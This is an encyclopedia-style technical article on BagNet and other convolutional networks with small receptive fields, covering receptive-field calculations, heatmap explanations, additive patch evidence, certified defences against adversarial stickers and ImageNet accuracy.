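# Convolutional Networks with Small Receptive Fields and Their Interpretability

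## Receptive fields, local evidence and kinds of explanation

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that passes an image through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a label for what the image shows. Each unit in a layer takes its input from a small neighbourhood of the layer below, and the layer applies the same calculation at every position. After enough layers, a single unit near the output can depend on the whole image. Networks with such units tend to be highly accurate, but their output is hard to explain because the effect of any one part of the image may depend on all the other parts.

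Some researchers have built classifiers that keep the image region behind each final unit small, score every such patch for every class, and average the scores. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced one such network, BagNet, with patches as small as 9 by 9 pixels. Every prediction comes with a grid of patch scores, which serves as its explanation. Whether the explanation is correct and whether it is useful to a reader are separate questions, and both rest on ideas older than BagNet.

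### Convolution and the receptive field

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for colour. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights, called a kernel, across this grid. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights, adds the products, and in most networks sets a negative result to zero (the "ReLU" operation). Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the result as max(wᵀx, 0), where x is the patch under the window and w the weights. The results form a new grid called a feature map. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces its own map. Training adjusts the weights but not the layer's geometry, which the designer sets.

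Kernel size, stride and depth determine that geometry. Kernel size k is the width of the window. Stride s is the number of positions the window moves at each step, so a stride of 2 roughly halves the width of the next grid. Depth is the number of layers. Pooling layers, which take the maximum or the average inside a window, also have a kernel size and a stride.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. Let r_l be its width in pixels after layer l, and j_l the distance in image pixels between neighbouring units of that layer. Both start at 1 for the image itself, and then:

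```
r_l = r_(l-1) + (k_l - 1) * j_(l-1)
j_l = j_(l-1) * s_l
```

The first line holds because a kernel of width k spans k − 1 gaps between units, each j pixels wide in the image, and the receptive fields of the units at the two ends extend beyond these gaps. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), a study of deep reinforcement learning, works through the calculation for a network called Impala, whose first three layers are as follows.

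| Layer | k | s | Receptive field r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Max pooling | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The stride in the pooling layer doubles what every later layer adds to the receptive field, which is why fields grow so fast in deep networks. If the last layer has a 1 by 1 kernel instead, k − 1 is zero and the field stays at 5 pixels, although the layer still computes new features from the channels at each position. Designers can therefore add any number of these layers without widening the receptive field, and networks with restricted receptive fields depend on this.

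Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, solved the recursion. The final width is 1 plus the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) times the product of the strides before that layer. In a network with parallel paths, such as ResNet, the path with the largest field sets the width, provided that the paths are aligned. They obtained widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 2,071 for Inception-v4. An earlier layer-by-layer table for VGG, in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), also ends at 212. Input images for these models are often 224 by 224 pixels, so the field of a final unit in ResNet-50 is more than twice as wide as the image.

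Across the networks Araujo and colleagues listed, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the receptive field's width, and they conjectured that high-level recognition needs a large field. But the networks also differed in depth, width and other ways, and Araujo and colleagues call for experiments that vary kernels and strides within one architecture, which restricted networks come close to providing.

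The formula applies only to the finished classifier. During training, batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs, uses statistics from the whole layer, so every unit depends on the entire image. At inference, it leaves the receptive field unchanged.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The formula gives a unit's theoretical receptive field. The pixels inside it do not affect the unit equally, because central pixels reach it along many paths through the layers and pixels at the edge have very few. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured a pixel's impact by the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel, or how much the value changes when the pixel changes slightly.

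In a one-dimensional network with n layers, stride 1, kernels of width 2, all weights equal to one and no ReLU, the derivative of an output with respect to a pixel is the number of paths between them. This number is a binomial coefficient, and for large n the coefficients approximate a bell curve. For uniform kernels of width k, the standard deviation of the curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of width-3 kernels have a theoretical receptive field of 41 pixels and a standard deviation of about 3.7, so nearly all the influence comes from the middle 15 pixels or so. The region with non-negligible influence is called the effective receptive field. It grows with √n while the theoretical field grows with n, so it covers a smaller fraction of the theoretical field as the network gets deeper.

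The proof covers linear networks and needs extra independence assumptions for ReLU. In simulations, the effective field still grew roughly as predicted, with a slope of 0.56 on a logarithmic scale instead of 0.5. Training enlarged the effective field of a network that labels every region of a street scene from about 100 pixels across to almost 150, compared with a theoretical field of 505 pixels. A second network, for the 32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, had a theoretical field of 74 pixels, but its effective field still did not fill the image after training.

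Only the theoretical receptive field supports a guarantee of locality, because input outside it has exactly zero influence on the output, for every image and every setting of the weights. A small effective field does not show that ordinary networks are already local and need no restriction. The effective field depends on the weights and usually on the input, and, as *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (2020) points out for a network that turns satellite data into radar images, no one can calculate it from the architecture alone. Its edge is a cut-off that the researcher picks; Luo and colleagues used two standard deviations in their experiments. It is also based on a derivative, which describes small changes, so a strong pattern far from the centre of a particular image may still change the output.

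The terms are not quite standard. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a unit. Luo and colleagues, and most later work, call this area the theoretical receptive field.

A unit's theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that can affect its output, so a field that covers the whole image excludes nothing. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, call such a field too coarse for explanation and instead estimate which pixels drove a given unit in each image. Restricted networks address the same problem by shrinking the theoretical field itself.

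### From feature maps to a class score

A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Early networks computed the logits with fully connected layers, in which every position of the last feature maps has its own weight for every output. This made it hard to trace a score back to a location in the image.

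Lin and colleagues replaced those layers with global average pooling. Their last layer produces one feature map per class, and the average of each map goes directly into the softmax. Averaging has no weights to overfit, and on CIFAR-10 it gave a test error of 10.41%, against 11.59% for a fully connected layer in the same network. Averaging also discards position, since a feature adds the same amount to the average wherever it occurs.

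Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, saw that pooling of this kind yields a map for free. Let f_k(x, y) be the value of feature map k at grid position (x, y), and w_k the weight that connects the pooled map to a class. The class score is a sum over maps and positions, and the order of summation does not matter:

```
S = Σ_k w_k Σ_(x,y) f_k(x,y) = Σ_(x,y) M(x,y),   with M(x,y) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x,y)
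```

M is the class activation map. Its values add up exactly to the score, apart from the constant factor between a sum and an average. To display the map, Zhou and colleagues enlarge its grid, which is 14 by 14 in two of their networks, to the size of the image.

The map is exact only for the grid cells, not for the pixels beneath them. In an ordinary network each cell of M can depend on the whole picture, so a bright cell at the upper left does not prove that the evidence lies there, an objection that Brendel and Bethge raise. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about another family of classifiers and adds that smoothly enlarging a map leads non-experts to mistake it for a pixel-by-pixel estimate. Experiments are needed to show how far a cell reflects the pixels beneath it in practice.

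Class activation maps require a network that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that requirement. It takes the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each feature map of a late layer, averages the gradient over positions to get a weight for that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The weights agree with those of Zhou and colleagues on the kind of network they used. On other networks, the weights are a linear approximation to what the remaining layers do. Because the method discards negative evidence, the map may not add up to the logit. Grad-CAM is thus a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that wasn't built to supply it.

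Grad-CAM maps can reveal that a classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being what people mean by the label. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which helped predict the label because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% when the training set included more male nurses and female doctors.

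### Bag-of-features classifiers

Before deep learning, the standard approach to image classification used local evidence and ignored its position. *Introduction to the Bag of Features Paradigm for Image Classification and Retrieval* (O'Hara and Draper, 2011) compares it to counting the words in a document. The method first describes small regions of many training images, typically using 128 numbers per region to record the directions of local brightness changes. It then clusters these descriptions, and each cluster becomes a "visual word". For a new image, it assigns each local description to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. A classifier takes these counts as input.

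A large retrieval system of the time might have had 100,000 visual words and 5,000 local features per image, so at least 95% of the counts were zero. The counts did not record where a feature lay or what was next to it. Some later versions restored a little information about position by dividing the image into quarters, and those into quarters again, and counting visual words separately in each part.

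These systems did better than one might expect. They are usually judged by top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses. Brendel and Bethge put the older methods at up to 75%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a similar result for the winning entry of 2011, a top-5 error of 25.8%, or 74.2% accuracy. That entry came from a team known for Fisher vectors, an elaboration of the basic scheme, so 75% is the best result for the whole family of methods, not the score of plain counting. The convolutional network that won in 2012 cut the error to 16.4%.

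If the classifier applied to visual-word counts is linear, each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the image contains, so a person can see how much each part contributed. This is not true of a non-linear classifier. Older visual-word models with linear classifiers had a transparency that class activation maps lack, but their features were hand-designed and comparatively weak. Networks with small receptive fields keep the linear sum but learn the features.

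### Three questions about an explanation

People call a heatmap "good" for at least three reasons, and treating them as one causes much confusion. The map may be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. It may highlight the place an expert would mark. Or it may help a person do a task, such as catching the model's errors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls it a common mistake to conflate faithfulness with usefulness.

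Location and faithfulness need separate tests. For location, researchers often use the Pointing Game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of the map lies inside an annotated object. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) classes this as a measure of plausibility, meaning whether the map looks right to people, and advises against relying on such measures alone. Faithfulness is harder to test because for most deep networks nobody has the true answer to compare with. As a substitute, Selvaraju and colleagues covered parts of the image, recorded how the network's score changed, and compared the result with the heatmap. Grad-CAM reached 70.58% on a version of the Pointing Game, but its rank correlation with the covering test was only 0.254, compared with 0.208 for class activation maps.

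Usefulness has to be measured with people, and the other two measures, location and faithfulness, predict it badly. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) compared the location scores of heatmaps with the accuracy of people who used those heatmaps to judge a classifier's answers. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 in one comparison and close to zero in the others. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested post-hoc methods in three practical scenarios and found that faithfulness was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to usefulness. Both results concern post-hoc maps, and the faithfulness scores are proxies, so neither settles how much an exact map would help its reader.

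A map of a single picture can be faithful to the model, disagree with an expert, and help some users but not others. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people are often holding the fish in photographs. Suppose the map for one such photograph is brightest on the fingers. It is faithful, since the class score is the average of the patch scores it shows. A fish expert asked to outline the tench would mark a different area. The map would help an engineer looking for shortcuts, but not an angler who wants to know how to tell a tench from a carp.

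## What a small receptive field guarantees about a prediction

A BagNet's evidence map, its grid of patch scores, is exact because each score depends only on a small patch of the image and the network takes a plain average of the scores. Both facts hold for every image and any weights training produces, so they don't need to be shown by experiment.

### How BagNet differs from ResNet-50

ResNet-50 starts with a 7 by 7 convolution and a pooling layer, followed by 16 blocks in four stages. Each block has three convolutions, with kernels of width 1, 3 and 1, and a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. The 3 by 3 convolutions account for nearly all of the network's receptive field, so Brendel and Bethge replaced most of them with 1 by 1 convolutions. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) applies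 BagNet-33 to muscle scans and describes its layers. BagNet-33 starts with a 1 by 1 and then a 3 by 3 convolution. After that, only the first block of each stage has a 3 by 3 kernel, so the blocks keep four of their original 16.

The recursion for receptive fields gives these widths:

| Layer | k | s | Receptive field r | Spacing j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 by 1 convolution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
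| Opening 3 by 3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Stage 1, first block | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 2 |
| Stage 2, first block | 3 | 2 | 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 4 |
| Stage 3, first block | 3 | 2 | 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 | 8 |
| Stage 4, first block | 3 | 1 | 17 + 2 × 8 = 33 | 8 |

All the other convolutions have 1 by 1 kernels and stride 1, so they change neither column. Removing the 3 by 3 kernel in stage 4 gives the BagNet with a field 17 pixels wide, and removing those in stages 3 and 4 gives the one with a field 9 pixels wide.

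If the convolutions add no border of zeros around the image, a 33-pixel window that moves in steps of 8 fits into 224 pixels at 24 positions, so BagNet-33 scores a 24 by 24 grid of 576 overlapping patches. The same calculation gives 26 by 26 for BagNet-17, which matches the figure in *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020). The last window ends at pixel 217, so the last seven rows and columns of the image have no effect on the prediction.

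Implementations vary, and the BagNet-33 of Abbaspour Onari and colleagues has a grid of only 14 by 14. A stride of 2 in the last stage would explain this. The receptive field would still be 33 pixels, because a layer's stride only affects the receptive fields of later layers.

The convolutions turn each patch of the image into 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier, the same one at every position, turns these into one logit per class. The network averages the logits of each class over all patches, and the softmax converts the averages into probabilities. The image doesn't have to be cut up, because one pass over the whole image is equivalent to splitting it into patches, as Brendel and Bethge explain in their released code (*bag of local features models*). Training uses ResNet's standard ImageNet recipe and needs only a label for the whole image, not for each patch.

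The fine grid makes the network slower. BagNet-33 ends with 576 units, compared with 49 in ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid. Brendel and Bethge processed about 155 images per second with BagNets and 570 with ResNet-50.

A BagNet-33 patch covers about 2% of the image. For ResNet-50, *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) reports a receptive field of 427 pixels, while other authors give 483. The figures differ because they describe two versions of the network. In the original ResNet, the first 1 by 1 convolution of a stage has a stride of 2. PyTorch's version moves that stride to the following 3 by 3 convolution, according to a comment in its code. The 3 by 3 convolution in the original therefore works on a grid twice as coarse and adds twice as many pixels to the field. Over stages 2, 3 and 4, the extra width is 8 + 16 + 32 = 56 pixels, which is the difference between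 the two figures.

### The image logit is the average of the patch logits

Let h_i be the 2,048 features of patch i, N the number of patches, w the weights of one class and b a constant that the classifier adds for that class. Averaging and the classifier are both linear, so they can trade places, as they do in a class activation map:

```
z = w · (1/N Σ_i h_i) + b = 1/N Σ_i (w · h_i + b) = 1/N Σ_i z_i
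```

The constant b can move inside the sum because the average of N copies of b is b, so no separate constant remains. Here z is the image's logit, z_i is the logit of patch i, and the grid of all the z_i is the evidence map for that class.

The equation applies to logits, not probabilities. The softmax comes after the averaging, so a patch's effect on the final probability depends on how close the classes' logits already are. With two classes, a patch that raises the difference between their logits from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%. If the difference was already 5, the same patch raises the probability from 99.3% to 99.8%.

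For the same reason, a high value in one class's map may have little to do with why the network predicted that class. Suppose a patch of grey fur has a logit of 8 for both "husky" and "malamute". The patch is bright in the husky map but does nothing to separate the two classes. To see why the network predicted one rather than the other, a reader has to subtract one map from the other, which linearity allows.

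### Changes far apart add up

Suppose someone alters several separate regions of an image, and write δ_i for the change to region i. If more than q pixels lie between the regions, Brendel and Bethge show that a BagNet-q satisfies

```
z(x) − z(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [ z(x) − z(x + δ_i) ]
```

where z(x) is the logit of image x. The drop in the logit from making all the changes at once equals the sum of the drops from making each one alone. The proof is short. A patch is only q pixels wide, so it can overlap at most one of the altered regions, and its logit changes by the same amount whether or not the other regions change too. Averaging the patch logits then adds up these separate effects.

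If an image has four patches whose logits for some class are 6, 2, 1 and −1, the image's logit is their average, 2. Lowering only the first patch from 6 to 2 reduces the image's logit by 1, and lowering only the third from 1 to −1 reduces it by 0.5. With both changes, the patch logits are 2, 2, −1 and −1, and their average is 0.5. The total drop is 1.5, the sum of the two separate drops, as the equation requires. An engineer who covers up a suspicious region can therefore read the effect from the map, and that effect will be the same whatever changes in distant parts of the image.

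Additivity also limits what the network can represent. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of only five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Suppose each wheel adds 200 to the sum of the patch logits and the frame, saddle and handlebars together add 250. The bicycle then scores 650 and the loose wheels score 1,000. This result depends on the learned weights, since the bicycle would score higher if its other parts added more than three wheels do. But whatever the weights, a wheel adds the same amount with or without a frame next to it, so the network cannot raise the score for a correct arrangement.

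Shuffling the patch logits doesn't change their average, but cutting up the image and shuffling the pieces can change the prediction. The patches overlap, so shuffling the pieces creates new patches across every seam, with edges that were not in the original. Brendel and Bethge acknowledge that this makes a clean scrambling test difficult.

### Why the network needs both properties

Many networks average local logits without restricting the receptive field. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, derives the same decomposition for any classifier that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, which includes ResNet-50 and many vision transformers. But as with class activation maps, each local logit can depend on the whole image, so the additivity equation fails. Karjauv treats the grid cells as independent pieces of evidence, and calls this a working assumption that is not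 strictly true. How close it is to true for ordinary networks has to be measured.

Small patches alone are not enough either. Suppose that, in the four-patch example, the score is no longer the plain average but the average minus 1, with negative results set to zero. The original score is then 1. The first change alone lowers it to 0 and the second alone lowers it to 0.5, so the separate drops add up to 1.5. Both changes together also lower it to 0, a drop of only 1. The effect of the second change now depends on whether the first has been made. Brendel and Bethge make this objection to an earlier hybrid network, which extracted features from patches of 14 by 14 pixels but passed them to a non-linear classifier, so its decision could not be divided among the patches.

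The method of combining patches matters as much as the classifier. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), which studies the detection of tiny objects in large images, compares averaging with three alternatives. Max pooling keeps only the highest value of each feature, so a patch below the maximum has no influence until the maximum falls. Logsumexp (the logarithm of the summed exponentials) is a smooth version of max pooling. Attention pooling gives each position a weight and makes the weights sum to one, so a conspicuous object in one corner lowers the weight of everything else. All three can suit a task in which one small region determines the label, but none satisfies the additivity equation.

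### Components that break locality

The receptive field width calculated from kernel sizes and strides is correct only if every layer computes each output from a local neighbourhood. Several common components combine information from all positions. A designer can add one to a restricted network without noticing that each local output can now depend on the whole image, because the convolutions stay the same and the calculation still gives 9 or 33 pixels.

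A single self-attention layer widens every receptive field to the whole image, because it updates each position with a weighted mixture of all positions. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks, a popular addition to convolutional networks, also do this, though less obviously. They average each feature map over the entire image, use these averages to compute a multiplier for each map, and rescale the maps. The multipliers therefore depend on every pixel, even though the convolutions remain local.

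Normalisation that uses the current image's statistics breaks the guarantee that a unit depends only on the pixels in its receptive field. Batch normalisation does not break it in a finished network, but instance normalisation does, because it rescales each feature map by that map's own mean and spread, normally at test time as well. *Needles in Haystacks* adapts BagNet to fields of 9, 33 and 177 pixels and replaces batch normalisation with instance normalisation, so even a unit with a nominal field of 9 pixels depends on the whole image. The outside information enters only through two numbers per feature map and layer, which may hardly matter for a study of accuracy but still breaks the guarantee.

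Image preprocessing can also break locality. The Brendel and Bethge code preserves it by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation, but adjusting each image by its own average brightness would not. A direct test for all these cases is to change the pixels outside a patch, run the finished network again, and check whether the patch's logit changes. In a strictly local network, it stays the same apart from rounding errors.

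### Other ways to keep the field small

Replacing 3 by 3 kernels with 1 by 1 kernels is one of several ways to restrict a network's receptive field. The network keeps its depth, so a patch still passes through about 50 layers. It also processes all the patches in one pass, and overlapping patches share most of the computation. However, a 1 by 1 kernel has one ninth as many weights as a 3 by 3 kernel, so the restricted network may do worse simply because it is smaller. To compensate, *Needles in Haystacks* uses 2.5 times as many filters in the layers with smaller kernels.

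A designer could also get the same guarantee by cutting off an ordinary network early and attaching the classifier there, but the features would be much simpler. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 35 pixels at the end of its first stage, almost the same as BagNet-33. By that point, an image has gone through only 10 convolutions, and each position has 256 features instead of 2,048.

The third method, used by the chest X-ray classifier MedicalPatchNet, is to cut the image into patches, run a complete classifier on each one separately, and average the results. This guarantees that each patch's result depends only on pixels inside that patch, even if the classifier uses self-attention or instance normalisation. If the patches do not overlap, each pixel belongs to exactly one of them, although the cuts may split a lesion between two patches.

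Processing overlapping crops separately repeats computation on every pixel they share. The 576 patches of BagNet-33 contain 12.5 times as many pixels as the image they come from. Xiang and colleagues compared BagNet-17 with a network that classifies many 25-pixel-wide bands of the image one at a time. BagNet-17 took 12.1 milliseconds per image, and the other network took 387.9 milliseconds. The researchers recommend small kernels when the two approaches protect equally well against attacks.

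### What the guarantee leaves out

Everything so far concerns how the network combines patches, and Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for this step. Inside a patch, a deep non-linear network turns 33 × 33 × 3 = 3,267 colour values into a logit, and this computation is as hard to follow as that of any other deep network. If a patch shows fingers on a green background, the map gives its exact contribution to "tench", but a person looking at the patch still has to guess whether the skin colour, the edges or the green was responsible.

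The overlap between patches limits how finely the map can locate evidence. Neighbouring patches in BagNet-33 are 8 pixels apart and share 25 of their 33 columns. A pixel away from the border lies in at least 16 patches and sometimes in 25, whereas the pixel in the top left corner lies in only one. When the map is drawn over the image, each value usually appears as a square of about 8 by 8 pixels, but the evidence for it may lie anywhere in the 33 by 33 patch. Brendel and Bethge call their heatmaps "very precise", which is true of the patch scores but overstates how precisely the heatmaps locate evidence within a patch. A small dark spot can also produce a bright blob several squares wide, because every patch that contains the spot may respond to it.

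Some of what drives a prediction has no specific location. Suppose one hospital's scanner gives its images a faint grain, and most of the hospital's patients are ill. A network could learn to add 0.5 to the "ill" logit of every patch with the grain. The image's logit then rises by 0.5, as much as if a lesion had added 12 to each of 24 patches. The lesion would stand out in the map, but the grain would raise the whole map evenly, so a viewer would probably miss it, particularly if the software rescales the colours for each image. The map is still faithful, since it includes all of the 0.5, but it is a poor way to discover a shortcut that is present across the whole image. Comparing average map values between hospitals would work better. The classifier's constant b also adds the same amount to every cell, and it does not depend on the image.

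### How far an adversarial sticker can reach

Locality is also useful for security. An adversarial patch, called a sticker here to avoid confusion with BagNet patches, is a small area of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make the classifier fail. The attacker might print it and attach it to a road sign. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with stickers covering 3% of the image, it misclassified 99.9% of their ImageNet test images.

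A small receptive field limits the number of final units such a sticker can affect. Let the sticker be p pixels wide, the field r pixels wide and the spacing between units s pixels. Along one side of the image, a field overlaps the sticker only if it starts at one of p + r − 1 consecutive pixels. Fields start at every s-th pixel, so the number of affected units per side is at most

```
k = ceil((p + r − 1) / s)
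```

where ceil means rounding up. A square sticker can reach at most k × k units. For a sticker 32 pixels wide, about 2% of a 224-pixel image, the formula gives these worst cases:

| Network | r | s | Grid | Units reached | Share of grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 3% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 26 × 26 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 24 × 24 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 11% |
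| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 7 × 7 | all 49 | 100% |

The figures in the table are upper limits. A sticker near the edge of a unit's theoretical field often has little influence on the unit, because the effective field is smaller. In ResNet-50, the 3% stickers spoiled far fewer local predictions than the upper limit, raising the share of grid positions with a wrong top class from 59.9% to 84.4%. Nearly all the images were still misclassified, which points to a second weakness, the averaging.

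A plain average does not limit how much one patch can contribute. Suppose BagNet-17 scores the right class 2 points above a wrong one on each patch. The 640 patches that do not overlap the sticker then give the right class a total lead of 1,280. The 36 patches that do overlap it can overturn this lead if each scores the wrong class about 36 points higher, and nothing in the architecture prevents that. Xiang and colleagues found that successful stickers do produce abnormally large logits for the wrong class. A BagNet with ordinary averaging is therefore not guaranteed to resist stickers, however small its receptive fields are.

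*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) limits the influence of each patch by passing every patch logit u through the function tanh(0.05u − 1), whose values lie between −1 and 1. Each patch that overlaps the sticker can then add or subtract at most 2 from the difference between two classes, so 36 such patches can add or subtract at most 72. If the right class leads every other by more than 72 in the sum over the remaining patches, a sticker in that position cannot change the prediction. Showing this for every possible position proves that no sticker of that size can change the prediction for that image.

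Xiang and colleagues went further by removing suspicious evidence. Their defence sets negative logits to zero and then, for each class, finds the k by k window with the most evidence, deletes it, and adds up the rest. This removes the huge scores an attacker might produce for a wrong class, and modest scores have little effect. Against stickers covering 1% of an ImageNet picture, the defence provably gave the right answer for 32.3% of test images, compared with 13.4% for Clipped BagNet. On images without stickers, its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 49.5% for Clipped BagNet and 56.5% for an undefended BagNet-17. *DetectorGuard* (2021) applies the combination of BagNet and clipping to object detectors, where the attacker tries to make an object disappear. Because all negative values are set to zero, a sticker can erase evidence from the patches it overlaps but cannot push the total below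 what the other patches supply.

In tests on ten ImageNet classes with stickers covering 3% of the image, the masking defence with BagNet-33 was right on 96.3% of clean images and provably right under attack on 82.1%. With BagNet-17, which has a smaller receptive field, the figures were 94.8% and 83.0%. The larger field improved accuracy on clean images, but it also let the sticker affect more units.

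The clipping defence changes each patch score separately before the sum, so the clipped scores still form an exact map and the effects of distant changes to the image still add up. The masking defence deletes parts of the image based on a comparison of windows across the whole image, so whether a patch counts depends on evidence elsewhere. The effects of distant changes then no longer add up, even though every unit still has a small receptive field.

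## Accuracy and learned features of networks with small receptive fields

### Accuracy on ImageNet

BagNets become more accurate as their patches get wider. In 2019, Brendel and Bethge reported a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet for BagNet-17 and 87.6% for BagNet-33. BagNet-17 roughly matches a single AlexNet, the network behind the winning entry in the 2012 ImageNet competition. The two BagNets differ in only one kernel, so most of the 7.1-point gain probably comes from the wider patches rather than the extra weights.

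Both figures are well above the 75% achieved by the best hand-designed bag-of-features systems. Those systems also made little use of position, so BagNet's advantage must come from better local features. For most ImageNet photographs, patches that each cover 2% of the image contain enough evidence to put the right label among the top five guesses out of 1,000 possible labels.

Ordinary networks are now much more accurate than BagNets. Karjauv lists a top-5 accuracy of 95.1% for a ResNet-50 and 96.9% for MaxViT, which combines convolutions with self-attention. BagNet-33 has a top-5 error of 12.4%, about two and a half times the ResNet-50's 4.9%. Part of the gap comes from training. Brendel and Bethge used PyTorch's default script of the time, and newer recipes have since raised ResNet-50's accuracy without changing its architecture. BagNets are also several times slower.

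The gap is wider in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares 54.6% for PatchGuard, the masking defence built on BagNet-17, with more than 80% for a standard ResNet-50. Masking explains little of this difference, since it lowers BagNet-17's accuracy by only one or two points.

The PatchCURE defence uses restricted layers followed by unrestricted ones, and the designer chooses where to switch. An earlier switch makes the defence more accurate but slower. Its restricted model, ViT-SRF, is a vision transformer whose self-attention stays within small groups of image tiles, which can limit the receptive field to 32 by 32 pixels. The fastest versions of PatchCURE beat earlier defences of similar speed by 16 to 23 points, both in accuracy on clean images and in provable accuracy under attack. *MRCert* (2026), a later defence against stickers,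 still uses ViT-SRF and sets the switch at 6 on a scale from 0 to 12. These models are designed for security rather than explanation, and once unrestricted layers combine the patches, the score no longer divides exactly among them.

### What the highest-scoring patches show

To see what a BagNet had learned about a class, Brendel and Bethge ran it on all the ImageNet validation images and collected the patches with the highest logits for that class. They split these patches into those from images of the class, which show the features the network relies on, and those from other images, which show the mistakes those features cause.

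For "book jacket", the top patches contain text from the cover, and the network confuses book jackets with T-shirts and websites that have writing on them. For "groom", the patches contain the edge between a suit and a neck, which also appears in pictures of many other classes. Flamingo patches show beaks, which leads to confusion with storks and other birds. Typewriter keys often count as evidence for a hand-held computer.

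Only some of these features are shortcuts. A beak is part of a flamingo, and a person might also give it as a reason for the label. The fingers in the tench patches belong to the angler, so they are a shortcut. Cover text is a less clear case, because most book jackets have text, but a patch 33 pixels wide rarely shows what the text is printed on. To recognize a T-shirt with text on it, the network needs other patches, perhaps with folds of cloth, to outweigh the lettering.

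Brendel and Bethge also looked at images that both BagNet-33 and the ordinary network VGG-16 got wrong. BagNet-33 labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because pieces of green cucumber in it have edges like those of an apple. It labelled a miniskirt "book jacket" because of some letters in the picture, and it mistook a green blanket for guacamole. The three highest-scoring patches beside each map make these errors easy to understand. For example, the patches from a picture of a thimble look like a gas mask when seen in isolation.

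Such galleries show extreme cases. BagNet-33 divides the 50 ImageNet validation images of each class into a total of 28,800 patches, and the gallery shows the top seven. Brendel and Bethge remark that BagNets largely ignore the background, such as the forest behind a deer, but they base this on the maps of only ten randomly chosen images. The greenish background in the tench patches suggests that the network does use the background for some classes.

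### How much the size of a patch score matters

A test in the appendix of the BagNet paper suggests that a few extreme patches usually don't decide a prediction, so the galleries may not summarize the network well. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit of BagNet-33 with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, then averaged as before, so that each class's score was the share of patches above the threshold. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

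Counting the patches whose logits exceed a threshold, instead of averaging the logits, could have reduced accuracy much more. Suppose one class has a logit of 30 on 60 patches, another has a logit of 15 on 100 patches, and both have logits of zero on all other patches. The first class ranks higher under ordinary averaging because its logits sum to 1,800, against 1,500 for the second. With a threshold of 10, the second ranks higher, with 100 patches against 60. Reversals that push the correct label out of the top five must be fairly rare in practice, so on ordinary photographs BagNet-33 works much like older models that count visual words.

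This means that the area of the bright region in an evidence map usually matters more than its peak brightness. However, the result depends on a well-chosen threshold, and it describes accuracy over a whole dataset, so one strong patch may still decide the outcome for a single image. The result also does not extend to adversarial stickers, which work by producing abnormally large logits.

### Testing whether a task needs a global view

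If a network cannot relate distant parts of an image, its accuracy on a task is a lower bound on what local evidence alone can achieve. Brendel and Bethge proposed using BagNets with different patch sizes to measure this bound. The test is most informative for tasks that seem to require the whole image.

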